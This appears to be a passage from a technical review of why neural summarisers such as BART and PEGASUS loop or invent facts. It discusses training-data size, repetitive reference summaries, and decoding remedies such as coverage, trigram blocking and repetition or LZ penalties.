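A model may fail to use an answer that is in its input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The right answer is one, but the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the letters and counted them correctly. A summariser could similarly be uncertain because its encoder represents a long or confusing article badly.

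Koh and colleagues found that a model limited to the first 1,000 tokens of a document missed about 80% of the information needed for the reference summary, compared with about 20% at 8,000 tokens. If missing information leads models to invent content, longer inputs should reduce errors. For BART on scientific papers, the share of factually consistent sentences rose by about two percentage points for each additional thousand tokens. It also rose for PEGASUS and on government reports, but the increases were too small to be statistically significant.

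Summaries with more errors also tended to have a lower probability under a fine-tuned BART. The correlation between this probability and the annotators' factual scores was 0.32 for papers and 0.51 for reports. This agrees with the link between next-token uncertainty and hallucination in other summarisers. But a low probability can also reflect unusual wording. The annotators did not count repetition, so neither result is evidence about loops.

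Translation provides better evidence about both failures, because translation models also have a source to follow. Translation researchers classify loops as "oscillatory" hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that 60% to 80% of the hallucinations it examined in a language model's translations were of this type, so having a source does not prevent loops. Difficult sources alone do not explain the hallucinations either, since 2,178 English sentences triggered them when translated into Chinese, but only 5 to 19 did in other target languages.

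Another translation result goes against the proposed order. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) examined M2M, a family of sequence-to-sequence models. Loops made up a smaller share of hallucinations in languages with little training data than in better-resourced ones, and fluent text unrelated to the source made up a larger share. The proposed order predicts the opposite, because the models should have learned least about the languages with little data and so should repeat most in them. A model that cannot interpret the source may behave like an unconstrained language model, but the proposal would still need to explain why that leads to invention rather than loops.

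Larger M2M models also hallucinated less overall, but this does not contradict the proposal, because a stronger model may invent more often when it is uncertain but be uncertain less often. If a small model is uncertain of 40% of details and invents one in a fifth of those cases, it invents 8% of all details. If a larger model is uncertain of 15% and invents one in two fifths of those cases, it invents only 6%. Overall hallucination rates therefore cannot show whether the proposal is right, and neither can Maynez and colleagues' finding that pretraining slightly reduced hallucination on XSum.

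For BART and T5, the proposal makes a clear prediction only when the model lacks a fact. In those cases, models that are larger or were pretrained for longer should produce fewer loops and more unsupported entities after fine-tuning. Within one summary, supported details should come first, then invented ones, then repeats.

Goyal and colleagues' checkpoints of BART and PEGASUS partly test this view. They copied from the article at first and made more factual errors later, which resembles the shift from repetition to invention. However, copying from the article is usually faithful, while copying from the model's own output produces a loop. A summariser therefore has a safe option that a model answering from memory lacks. The BART and PEGASUS checkpoints also came from fully pretrained models, while the Pythia checkpoints that repeated most had barely begun pretraining.

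Summarisers may have other fallbacks. They may end the text, as Llama 3 70B often did, because fine-tuning on short references teaches them to stop. They may also use a stock phrase, as BART did when it summarised news after training on scientific papers. Ivgi and colleagues searched their models' outputs for copied training text and found only common patterns, so their three labels do not cover stock phrases.

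T5 would suit a direct test because it comes in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Researchers could fine-tune every size on the same articles and references, after removing references with unsupported entities so that the models did not learn to invent facts from them. They would then delete one fact from each test article, such as the day of the hearing, and let the decoder continue from "Judge Okafor heard the appeal in Leeds on". With greedy decoding and no trigram blocking, they could count how often each model invented a day, repeated itself, copied something else from the article or ended the sentence without giving a day. The same test on the complete articles would give a baseline. If the proposal holds for summarisers, deleting the fact should increase repetition mainly in the small models and invention mainly in the large ones.

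## Whether more training data reduces the failures

A summariser that loops or invents because it has learned too little should improve with more training data. But "more data" can mean four different things, and studies often change several of them at once:

- more ordinary text in pretraining
- more pairs of articles and reference summaries in fine-tuning
- more passes over the same pairs
- more varied pairs, with fewer phrases that recur from one reference to the next

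Nobody can change the number of pairs entirely on its own. If fine-tuning makes $P$ passes over $N$ pairs in batches of $B$, the number of updates to the network is

$$U=\frac{NP}{B}$$

At a given batch size, training on more pairs means making fewer passes over the data or more updates. Zhang and colleagues allowed 2,000 updates with batches of 256 for every small training set, so PEGASUS could go through 10 examples up to 51,200 times but 10,000 examples only 51 times. Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning*, instead made five passes over news sets of every size, which took about 3,400 updates for their smallest XSum set and about 15,900 for their largest. Extra updates can be harmful on XSum, where Goyal and colleagues found that factual errors increase as training goes on.

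The effect of the amount of pretraining is easier to isolate. Zhang and colleagues saved a smaller version of PEGASUS at several points during pretraining and fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same summaries. On XSum, ROUGE-2 was 10.8 without pretraining, 14.9 after 100,000 pretraining updates and 16.6 after 500,000. The model never reached the end of its pretraining text, so the later updates used new documents. However, the experiment measured only ROUGE. In Ivgi and colleagues' decoder-only models, longer pretraining replaced repetition with hallucination, and the same shift could occur in a summariser even as its ROUGE score rises.

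### Scarce pairs and untrained cross-attention

Both failures appear together in a model from *Sample Efficient Text Summarization Using a Single Pre-Trained Transformer* (Khandelwal, Clark and colleagues, 2019). They pretrained a 135-million-parameter language model on two billion words of Wikipedia and built two summarisers from it. The first was an encoder-decoder in which both halves started from the pretrained weights, but the cross-attention between them was initialised randomly. The second was a single network that took the article as input and generated the summary as a continuation, using its pretrained self-attention.

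They fine-tuned both on a random 1% of CNN/DailyMail, which is under 3,000 pairs, and on the full training set of 287,227. The ROUGE-2 scores were:

| Summariser | 1% of the pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder with untrained cross-attention | 2.3 | 17.0 |
| Single pretrained network | 13.1 | 17.7 |

The encoder-decoder scored 2.3 because it had to learn from the pairs how to use the article at all, and 3,000 pairs were too few. The other summariser scored higher with the same pretraining text and pairs, so scarce data alone cannot explain the result. Untrained attention alone cannot explain it either, because the gap almost closed with the full dataset.

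A fluent decoder may hinder that learning. When Khandelwal and colleagues pretrained only the decoder, ROUGE-2 was 6.9 after training on all 287,000 pairs, compared with 15.2 for the same design without pretraining. They suspect that a good decoder attached to a poor encoder learns to rely on its own predictions, which would mean that training on the full dataset did not correct this reliance.

The evidence about repetition and hallucination consists of a few example summaries. After training on 1% of the data, the encoder-decoder wrote one summary that kept repeating "the u.s." and others that kept repeating "the world's first time". For an article about a man near Boston who mails snow to customers in warmer states, the encoder-decoder wrote that a company hoped to sell "30,000 bottles of snow". The single network correctly reported that he would ship six pounds of snow in an insulated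 box. But it also wrote that Iran had won the World Cup after a nuclear deal with the United States, so pretrained attention did not prevent hallucination.

Khandelwal and colleagues did not count repetitions or hallucinated entities. They also trained for more passes on the small subsets but did not report how many more. Still, the sample summaries fit the view that a decoder with little usable information falls back on likely text, which may be repetition or a plausible invention.

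This handicap does not apply to BART, T5 or PEGASUS, since their pretraining tasks already require the decoder to use the encoder's output. It also matters much less when there are many training pairs. In *Turkish abstractive text summarization using pretrained sequence-to-sequence models* (2022), Baykara and Güngör built an encoder-decoder from a Turkish language model, with randomly initialized cross-attention. On a large news dataset, it scored 25.6 ROUGE-2, while mT5, the multilingual version of T5, scored 25.8 with pretrained cross-attention.

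### PEGASUS with 10 to 10,000 examples

To test how few training pairs a fully pretrained encoder-decoder needs, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the large PEGASUS model on the first 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples of each dataset. Crowdworkers rated some of the summaries from 1 (poor) to 5 (great). The table gives ROUGE-1 and, where available, the average rating. Reddit TIFU consists of informal stories summarized by the people who posted them.

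| Examples | XSum | Rating | CNN/DailyMail | Rating | Reddit TIFU | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.27 | – | 32.90 | – | 14.66 | – |
| 10 | 19.39 | 2.8 | 37.25 | 3.4 | 15.36 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 39.07 | 3.2 | 40.28 | 3.4 | 16.64 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 41.55 | 3.4 | 41.72 | 3.6 | 23.34 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 44.71 | – | 42.54 | – | 25.47 | – |
| All | 47.21 | 3.4 | 44.17 | 3.3 | 26.63 | 2.8 |
| Human summaries | – | 3.2 | – | 3.2 | – | 3.3 |

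On XSum, most of the gain came between 10 and 100 examples, where ROUGE-1 doubled. Crowdworkers' ratings rose much less, from 2.8 to 3.2. A hundred examples probably teach the model what a BBC opening sentence looks like more than they teach it to understand articles. Beyond 1,000 examples, the ratings did not change, although ROUGE-1 rose by almost six points.

The workers rated overall quality, not faithfulness, and they gave 3.2 to XSum's references, most of which contain unsupported details. A summary can evidently match the references in quality even if it also adds such details.

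Zhang and colleagues conclude that with 10 or more examples, PEGASUS was not measurably worse than human writers on XSum and CNN/DailyMail. That is a weak standard, because each model received fewer ratings than in their main experiment and a real difference could easily have gone undetected. On XSum, for example, the gap between 2.8 for PEGASUS and 3.2 for the human writers was not statistically significant. The drop on Reddit from 2.6 with 10 examples to 2.1 with 100 suggests that the ratings, or the models, were noisy.

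The small-data models used greedy decoding, the setting in which loops are most common, but Zhang and colleagues report only a general impression that PEGASUS rarely repeated itself. They did not count loops separately at 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, so we don't know whether a well-pretrained summariser needs many training pairs to avoid them. Their impression suggests, encouragingly, that it may not.

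### More pairs and more remembered entities

The best evidence that more training pairs can increase hallucination comes from Choubey and colleagues. They gave three summarisers trained on XSum a news article about the congressional investigation into the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. BART, PEGASUS and BRIO (a model trained further to rank its own candidate summaries by ROUGE) all wrote instead about the investigation into Russian meddling in the 2016 election, which XSum's reference summaries mention several times.

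To study such errors, they measured entity precision and the share of remembered entities, which appear in the generated summary and the reference but not in the article. Suppose the court article omits the day of the hearing, but its reference says "Tuesday". If a model writes "Judge Okafor heard the appeal in Leeds on Tuesday", one of its three entities is remembered. If it writes "Thursday" instead, none are remembered. Entity precision is 2/3 in both cases.

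An entity the model remembers from training is usually true, since a journalist wrote it in the reference summary, but it is still a warning sign because the model cannot have found it in the article. Remembering entities raises scores on a test set drawn at random from the same years of BBC news, because the same people and events recur in training and test articles. It stops helping when the news moves on to other people and events.

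Choubey and colleagues first divided the test articles by how many of the 4-grams in their references also occur in the training references. On XSum, existing models' ROUGE-2 scores were up to five times as high on the most familiar group as on the least familiar one. On CNN/DailyMail, the ratio was only about 1.5. The models also produced more remembered entities and had lower entity precision on the familiar XSum articles. The share of remembered entities rose most for REINA, which adds the summary of the most similar training article to the input. It more than tripled from the least to the most familiar group.

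They then trained BART on sets of increasing size. To build each set, they went through the XSum pairs in random order and skipped any pair that would make a 4-gram occur more than a fixed number of times in the chosen references. A limit of 2 left 44,000 pairs, a limit of 5 left 76,000, a limit of 10 left 102,000 and a limit of 25 left 136,000. Without a limit there were 204,000. They drew three sets for each limit and trained a model on each set.

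Average ROUGE rose as the training sets grew, but most of the gain was on test articles whose references resembled the training references. On the least familiar articles, models trained on 44,000 pairs scored almost as high as models trained on the full sets. As the sets grew, remembered entities also increased and entity precision fell. On the least familiar articles, precision fell without any increase in remembered entities, so the additional invented entities there did not match the reference.

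The harm depended on the dataset. CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries rarely contain entities that are missing from the source, and only about 0.6% of the entities in the summaries generated for it were remembered. On SamSum, a set of 14,700 chat dialogues paired with summaries, adding repetitive summaries did not raise the share of remembered entities in the same way. Adding training pairs seems to be harmful mainly when they repeat details that their sources lack.

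### Size, variety or longer training

The larger sets differed from the smaller ones in three ways. They had more pairs and more repeated phrases, and with five passes over each they also gave the model more updates. Choubey and colleagues ran a control for size. They compared the 44,000-pair XSum set that had the least repetition with a random set and a highly repetitive set of the same size, and did the same for CNN/DailyMail. These are the average ROUGE-2 scores:

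| 44,000 training pairs | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Least repetition | 18.33 | 19.61 |
| Random choice | 19.17 | 20.14 |
| Most repetition | 19.35 | 20.35 |

The repetitive sets gave the best average score, and the varied sets gave the best score on unfamiliar articles. The three sets were the same size, so the number of updates cannot explain the difference, and variety matters even at a fixed size. But ROUGE-2 is the only metric reported for the control, so we cannot tell whether variety also led to fewer invented entities, which is the more important question here.

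In another experiment, they trained BART for a single pass over artificial summaries, each a sentence removed from a document, as in PEGASUS's pretraining. The documents came from two large collections of news and news-like web pages, and the training sets ranged from 39,000 to 5.06 million examples. Entity precision still fell whenever they admitted more repetitive examples, so the harm does not require repeated passes. However, the larger sets again gave more updates.

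In that experiment, ROUGE-2 rose at first and then declined. Across the evaluation datasets combined, the best results came from sets with less than a tenth of the available documents. Examples of this kind reward guesses about the missing text, and more repetition probably makes those guesses easier to learn.

Repetitive reference summaries can affect wording as well as facts, and summarisers can overuse a phrase that is fairly rare in training. Salkar and colleagues point to a similar result in dialogue systems, where four stock replies made up 32% of the output in one experiment. One of them, "I don't know", occurred in only 0.4% of the training sentences. Their own study compared summarisers trained on different datasets but did not vary the amount of data, so it cannot show whether more training pairs would reduce stock phrases.

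### Changing a fact in the article

High remembered-entity scores might only mean that a model has useful background knowledge, so Choubey and colleagues tested what happens when the article contradicts or replaces that knowledge. They chose 50 entities that are common in XSum's training references and also occur in test references, then edited the matching articles by either changing the relevant fact or adding a missing one.

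One article describes a painting completed in 1602. After the date was changed to 1802, a summary could correctly call it a 19th-century painting, wrongly call it a 17th-century one, or leave out the period. In another article, about the Belfast Giants ice hockey team, the 2021–22 season was inserted, so a summary that still gave 2017–18 was wrong.

Each row covers 300 cases, with two edits to each article and three models for each limit. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of wrong answers among the summaries that mentioned the fact.

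| Training pairs | Correct | Left out | Wrong | Wrong when mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44,000 | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% | 41% |
| 76,000 | 35.7% | 35.7% | 28.7% | 45% |
| 102,000 | 40.3% | 30.7% | 29.0% | 42% |
| 136,000 | 45.0% | 26.3% | 28.7% | 39% |
| 204,000 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 36.0% | 51% |

Errors rose from 24% to 36% as training data was added, but the last column shows that reliability stayed about the same up to 136,000 pairs, while the summaries became more informative. The model trained on 44,000 pairs made fewer errors largely because it mentioned the fact less often. Reliability clearly worsened only with the final 68,000 pairs, which contain the most repeated phrases.

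The test is small for such a detailed interpretation. The 300 cases come from only 50 entities, and three models summarised the same edited articles, so the cases are not independent. Even if they were, the increase from 28.7% to 36.0% would have borderline statistical significance. The test is also harder than ordinary summarising because all the entities were common in the training references, so it measures how a model handles the facts it is most likely to have memorised.

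### A comparison on new articles

For a more practical test, Choubey and colleagues used 100 CNN articles published well after their training data. Three of them marked the most important information in each article and counted the hallucinated facts in each summary. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, was 0.82 for hallucinations and 0.64 for relevance.

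They compared models trained with a limit of 25 repetitions against models trained on all pairs. That limit left 136,000 pairs for XSum and 177,000 for CNN/DailyMail. They also tested the limit on BRIO, which first learns from all the pairs and then goes through the extra ranking stage. There they applied the limit only to the second stage. The figures are the share of articles for which each summary was better, and the rest were ties:

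| Training | Fewer hallucinations, limited | Fewer hallucinations, all | More relevant, limited | More relevant, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, fine-tuning | 17% | 13% | 34% | 24% |
| XSum, BRIO | 19% | 7% | 36% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail, fine-tuning | 7% | 2% | 30% | 29% |
| CNN/DailyMail, BRIO | 9% | 8% | 34% | 28% |

The limited models did better in every comparison, but mostly by a small margin. For ordinary fine-tuning on XSum, the summaries differed in faithfulness on only 30 articles, and the limited model did better on 17 of them, which could easily be chance. The result for BRIO on XSum is stronger, and the limited model's average ROUGE-2 was only slightly lower, at 24.99 compared with 25.31 when the ranking stage used all the pairs.

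The annotators had proposed the method themselves and may have favoured it, perhaps unintentionally. Their high agreement is only partly reassuring, because people who expect the same result can share a bias. The comparison also omits the 44,000-pair model, so it cannot show whether a much smaller training set would have been better still. In this comparison, an extra 68,000 XSum pairs brought no visible benefit on new articles.

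### Languages with few summaries

Comparing languages does not easily isolate the effect of summarisation data, because languages with little of it usually have less pretraining text too, and their tokenisers may split words badly. Either problem could cause errors that look like the result of having too few document-summary pairs.

In the Turkish study, Baykara and Güngör tested two versions of multilingual BERT on the same articles. One version could not process Turkish letters such as "ş" and "ğ" properly, and it scored 14.9 ROUGE-2 on one dataset, compared with 24.5 for the other. More training pairs would not have fixed the weaker version's vocabulary.

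They also merged two Turkish news datasets. mT5 had ROUGE-2 scores of 25.8 and 27.8 on the separate datasets and 27.6 on the merged one. These scores are not directly comparable because the test sets differ, but when they tested all three mT5 models on the same articles, the model trained on the merged data had the highest ROUGE-1. Merging added more article-summary pairs and more variety, since the articles came from different news sites. The share of new words in mT5's summaries stayed near 10%, so the gain did not come from much heavier copying.

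Baykara and Güngör did not measure how merging affected repetition or hallucinated entities. They blocked repeated trigrams, which would have hidden loops, and they read 100 outputs by hand but gave no error rate. In an example about a flood, models trained on large datasets still added details that were not in the article. One named a place called "istan", and another said the flood had affected many homes and businesses.

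Human judges in *From News to Summaries* (2024) checked summaries of 60 Hungarian articles and found unsupported information in about 20% of mT5's summaries, far below the roughly two thirds that Maynez and colleagues found on XSum. The datasets, models and questions all differ, but the result is a reason not to assume that models always hallucinate more in smaller languages. The judges still preferred an extractive summary in 60% of cases and mT5's abstractive one in 23%, because they disliked mT5's factual mistakes.

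A summariser can also learn from training pairs in another language. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*, Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023) trained a small add-on network on English summaries and combined it with others trained on Wikipedia in six languages, including Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. This improved ROUGE in the target languages, but the summaries contained more hallucinations than those of comparable English models. ROUGE and faithfulness also moved in opposite directions when Choubey and colleagues enlarged XSum.

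Their detector is likely to be less accurate on ordinary summaries than on the pairs used to test it. They trained it on machine-translated XSum pairs that four English detectors had picked out as the most or least faithful. It reached 95% accuracy on held-out translated pairs, but these were also extreme cases, and their labels came from the English detectors instead of human readers.

Qiu and colleagues also weighted each pair's loss by its faithfulness score. In a test of transfer from the other languages to English, this reduced the share of summary entities that did not appear in the article from 23.0% to 20.7%, a modest improvement that required no additional pairs. ROUGE-1 fell from 23.6 to 23.2.

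### Small datasets and newer models

Fine-tuning is still useful in these languages, even with more recent models available. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (Palen-Michel and Lignos, 2025) covers languages that include Khmer, Georgian and Haitian Creole, many with fewer than 1,000 training pairs. An mT5 model trained on all the available languages together had better ROUGE scores overall than language models of up to 70 billion parameters that were given only an instruction. A language model used as a judge rated the larger models higher, though Palen-Michel and Lignos doubt its reliability in these languages. ROUGE is biased toward mT5 here, because mT5 was trained on references in the same style as those in the test set.

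They also fine-tuned a separate mT5 model for each of seven languages, adding up to 6,000 artificial pairs to its training data. This raised ROUGE in nearly every case, but adding artificial pairs to the multilingual model brought no clear improvement. Two of their methods for making the pairs should have opposite effects on hallucination. One pairs a Wikipedia article with sentences copied from it, so the summary cannot contain an unsupported fact. The other starts from copied sentences and uses a model to write a new article around them. If that article omits a name or date from the summary, the pair trains the summariser to invent one. Neither method had consistently higher ROUGE, so ROUGE scores don't show whether adding this kind of data increases hallucination.

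Some failures in this study were of a different kind. Mixtral, a language model from 2023, responded to Khmer articles in English 76% of the time. Other failures included refusing the task and asking for an article that had already been provided. Palen-Michel and Lignos counted the English responses but not unsupported entities or loops, and they used no human judges, so their comparison gives no faithfulness rate for the newer models. Even a precise rate for a model released in 2026 would be weak evidence about the effect of summary pairs, because such models also differ from BART and PEGASUS in size, pretraining and later training.

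### Varying the number of pairs alone

None of these studies measures both repetition and invented entities while varying only the number of training pairs. Khandelwal and colleagues print examples of both failures but don't count them. Zhang and colleagues vary the number of pairs but don't measure faithfulness. Choubey and colleagues measure invented entities, but the repetition of training examples and the number of updates change along with dataset size.

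A better experiment would fine-tune BART on random sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. Changing the set size also changes either the number of passes over the data or the number of updates, so the experiment would need one schedule with fixed passes and another with fixed updates. A difference that appears only with fixed passes would suggest that the cause is longer training rather than the additional pairs.

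Random sets also contain more repeated phrases as they grow. To separate variety from size, researchers could reuse Choubey and colleagues' three kinds of 44,000-pair set and measure entity precision on each, which Choubey and colleagues did not report for that control. They could then repeat the experiment with references cleaned of unsupported names, dates and numbers. Nan and colleagues' name filter left 135,155 XSum pairs, so a cleaned set of 100,000 is feasible, although filtering dates and numbers as well would leave fewer. If adding pairs increased hallucination only with the original references, the cause would be the unsupported details in those references.

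Each model would summarise the usual test articles and articles published after its training data was collected, using greedy decoding and beam search, both without trigram blocking. The researchers would count repetition loops, compare the summaries' rep-n with that of the references, and have human readers check a sample of the entities. If loops were rare with 1,000 training pairs, collecting more summaries would do little to reduce repetition in a fully pretrained model, though it could still affect factual accuracy.

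## Whether repetition can be suppressed without harming faithfulness

Developers usually suppress repetition directly rather than wait for more data or a better model. They discourage the model from returning to parts of the source it has already used or repeating words it has already written. The risk is that a decoder prevented from repeating a correct word will substitute an incorrect one. Most measurements on summaries come from networks without pretraining, and the newest methods were developed for other tasks.

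### Coverage

A summariser can repeat itself because its cross-attention returns to a passage it has already summarised. Coverage, the remedy in *Get To The Point*, keeps a running total of where the model has looked. If $a_i^t$ is the attention weight on source word $i$ at step $t$, the coverage vector is

$$c^t=\sum_{t'=0}^{t-1}a^{t'}$$

This total feeds into the score that determines the next attention weights:

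$$e_i^t=v^\top\tanh(b+u\,c_i^t+A\,h_i+B\,s_t)$$

Here $h_i$ is the encoder's vector for the source word, $s_t$ is the decoder's state, and the network learns $v$, $b$, $u$, $A$ and $B$. The training loss also gains a penalty for looking at the same place again:

$$L_t=\lambda\sum_i\min(c_i^t,\,a_i^t)-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Suppose the source has three words and the first step puts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on them. If the second step uses the same weights, the penalty is 1, its maximum. If the second step uses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4.

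Feeding in the coverage vector without the penalty did not visibly reduce repetition. With $\lambda$ at 1, adding coverage for the last 3,000 training steps, about 1% of the total, reduced duplicate n-grams to roughly the level of the reference summaries. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing repetition in convolutional abstractive summarization*, found a smaller effect in a convolutional network trained on CNN/DailyMail, where coverage cut repeated trigrams from 32.6% to 13.0%.

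Coverage can help faithfulness by directing the decoder to other parts of the article. In one example from *Get To The Point*, the model without coverage wrote that Nigeria's new president would fight corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria" and then used the same phrase about violence. The article linked only the violence to the northeast. The version with coverage avoided both the repetition and the error. Neither paper measured faithfulness separately, though, so this is only an illustration.

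Coverage does not help when the article repeats a point, since the decoder can summarise each passage in turn. It is also hard to transfer to BART or T5. Their decoders have many cross-attention heads in every layer, so there is no single set of weights to add up, and they can copy from their own output through self-attention without attending to the source again. Nair and Singh (2021), in *On Reducing Repetition in Abstractive Summarization*, avoided the need for a single set of attention weights by adding up the probabilities of output words instead. In a small Transformer, this lowered the share of repeated 4-grams only from 24.2% to 22.1%.

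### Trigram blocking

The most common remedy is to block repeated trigrams during beam search, which needs no training. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) noticed that reference summaries in two news datasets almost never repeat a trigram, so they set a token's probability to zero if it would complete a trigram already in the summary. Lewis and colleagues used the same rule for BART.

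Reference summaries repeat trigrams a little more often than "almost never" suggests. Liu and colleagues report that 4% of the sentences in CNN/DailyMail's references share a trigram with another sentence in the same summary. Summaries average just under four sentences, so roughly one reference in ten must contain a repeat that trigram blocking would forbid.

Consider a summary that needs the same date twice:

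> The mill closed on 4 March 2019. Workers who left before 4 March 2019 cannot join the appeal.

The decoder can write "4" and "March" a second time, but trigram blocking rules out "2019" because it would repeat "4 March 2019". Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.90 for "2019", 0.04 for "2018" and 0.03 for "cannot". With blocking, greedy decoding writes "2018", which changes who can join the appeal. If "cannot" had been slightly more probable than "2018", the summary would have read "before 4 March cannot join", which is harmless. Whether blocking causes an error therefore depends on how the model ranks tokens to which it gives low probability.

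Beam search can sometimes avoid this error. Suppose "before" is followed by "4" with probability 0.6 and by "that" with probability 0.2. If "March" then has probability 0.95 and "2018" has 0.04, the path "4 March 2018" has probability 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.04, or about 0.02. If "date" follows "that" with probability 0.7 and "cannot" comes next with probability 0.8, the path "that date cannot" has probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.11. The search then picks the correct paraphrase, if that path is still in the beam when the block takes effect.

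The same restriction applies to names. If the judge's full name were Mary Grace Okafor, the decoder could not write it in full twice. Where the software counts tokens instead of words, even a single rare surname can be blocked. If the tokeniser splits "Okafor" into three pieces, the decoder can write the name only once, and a second attempt must end in a different piece.

### Summaries with and without blocking

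Liu and colleagues tested a plain convolutional summariser and another with their own attention filter, each with and without trigram blocking. After each clause is finished, the filter finds the parts of the article that the clause drew on most and reduces the attention they receive afterwards. Four judges scored 300 summaries from each system from 1 to 5, considering informativeness, coherence, grammar and factual errors together. The reference summaries received a 5 by default.

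| System | Repeated trigrams | Repeated sentences | ROUGE-1 | Judges' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 32.6% | 49.5% | 34.3 | 2.95 |
| Plain network with blocking | 0% | 0% | 36.8 | 3.62 |
| Attention filter | 5.1% | 6.7% | 36.3 | 4.42 |
| Attention filter with blocking | 0% | 0% | 37.3 | 3.75 |
| References | 0.4% | 4.0% | – | 5 |

Blocking helped the model that repeated itself constantly but hurt the one that seldom did. This would make sense if blocking prevents legitimate repetition in every model, but only some models produce loops for it to remove. ROUGE rose in both cases, so a developer relying on it would have kept blocking for both models.

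The drop from 4.42 to 3.75 looks too large to have come from blocking alone. If 6.7% of sentences were repeats, blocking should have changed at most about a quarter of the summaries, not counting those with repeats inside a single sentence. To lower the average that far, the changed summaries would have had to lose nearly three points each. Differences between the samples or the judges' preferences may have contributed.

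Blocking can produce a false statement, as it did for an article about the birth of Silas, the son of Justin Timberlake and Jessica Biel. The article also mentions a great-grandfather who died in 2012. Without blocking, the plain network wrote that the couple had announced their son's arrival, then wrote twice that they had announced the pregnancy in January. The first pregnancy sentence was correct and useful, but it begins with "the couple announced", like the sentence before it. With blocking, the network could not write that sentence and produced "silas randall timberlake , who died in 2012" instead.

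A method that banned repeated sentences by going back a few words made the same mistake about Silas, so the problem is not limited to trigrams. The method that worked regenerated the summary from the start, forbidding only the first word of the repeated sentence at the place where that sentence had begun. On the plain network, this method left 0.4% of trigrams repeated, the same as in the references, and scored 3.87. With the attention filter, it scored 4.57.

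Liu and colleagues' other example against blocking is mistaken. They object to a summary that says the footballer Dayot Upamecano has played for France, but the article says that he played for France's under-16 and under-17 teams. Their attention filter also produced errors, including a summary in which Chelsea had beaten Manchester United in a match that the article only previewed.

The judges' score does not isolate faithfulness, and neither network was pretrained. Blocking could therefore make BART's summaries less faithful, but this experiment does not measure that. Researchers could test it directly with little effort by generating BART's summaries with and without blocking and asking readers to check only those that differ.

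*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) describes a gentler way to remove repeats between sentences. The system writes each summary sentence from a different article sentence, which already avoids most repetition. It keeps several versions of each summary sentence and picks the combination with the fewest repeated n-grams, for example from 625 combinations when there are four sentences with five versions each. Trigram blocking still applies within each sentence, but the system removes repeats between sentences by choosing among complete sentences, so it doesn't have to replace a word partway through one.

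### Penalties on words already used

Random sampling also breaks up loops, but it increased hallucinations in Ivgi and colleagues' tests. Developers who want more predictable output often use penalties, which make repeats less likely without forbidding them. The repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already occurred, usually by dividing a positive score by a fixed number such as 1.2. Suppose "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are the only candidates, with scores of 12 and 11.5, which give them probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. If the summary has already mentioned Tuesday, the penalty lowers the score of "Tuesday" to 10 and raises the probability of "Thursday" to 0.82.

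The repetition penalty acts on single words, so it affects far more legitimate repeats than trigram blocking does. In a decoder-only model, the article is part of the same sequence as the summary. If the software applies the penalty to the whole sequence, it discourages the model from using any word in the article, including those it needs for a faithful summary.

A related setting, the presence penalty, subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token already in the output. It has the most effect where the model is undecided and the least in an established loop. Subtracting 1.2 from the score of a token with probability 0.6 is enough to make an unused alternative with probability 0.4 more likely. But if self-reinforcement has raised a token's probability to 0.999, the same deduction lowers it only to about 0.997.

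Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, tested repetition and frequency penalties on two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With the best setting of the repetition penalty, up to about 4% of answers still looped at low temperatures. Raising the penalty to 1.5 caused loops in as many as 45% of the distilled model's answers to a set of science questions. Ginart and colleagues explain that a strong penalty eventually rules out spaces, full stops and other tokens that any text needs. A frequency penalty, which grows with each use of a token, led the model to repeat one token until the penalty on it grew too large, and then to start repeating another.

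Their alternative, the LZ penalty, borrows from the compression method behind zip files. A compressor stores a repeated passage as a short reference to its earlier occurrence, so a token that continues a repeat adds almost nothing to the compressed length. The method adds a bonus to each token's score according to how much it would lengthen the compressed text:

$$\Delta=\begin{cases}\log_2 V & \text{if the token is not in the window}\\ \log_2\delta & \text{if it last occurred }\delta\text{ tokens back but does not extend a repeat}\\ \log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{d-l-1}{l\,d}\right)-1 & \text{if it extends a repeat of length }l\text{ from }d\text{ tokens back}\end{cases}$$

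$V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and the window covers 512 earlier tokens. The bonus is then multiplied by 0.15.

In the mill example, suppose the first "4 March" is 40 tokens back in the window. The repeat so far has length 2, so "2019" gets log₂(1.46) − 1, or −0.45, which becomes −0.07 after multiplication. With a vocabulary of 128,000, an unused "2018" gets 17, which becomes 2.55. This difference raises the odds of "2018" relative to "2019" by a factor of about 14. The correct year, "2019", started out 22.5 times as likely as "2018" and is now only 1.6 times as likely.

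The LZ penalty reduced loops to effectively zero in both models, even with greedy decoding, and kept their accuracy on science and mathematics questions. It slowed generation by at most 0.55%. These results do not guarantee faithful summaries, because changing a name is more likely to make a summary wrong than changing the wording is to make a mathematics answer wrong. The method gives an unused word a bonus of 2.55 but a word last used 40 tokens ago only 0.8, so it favours new names over ones already mentioned.

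### Training against loops

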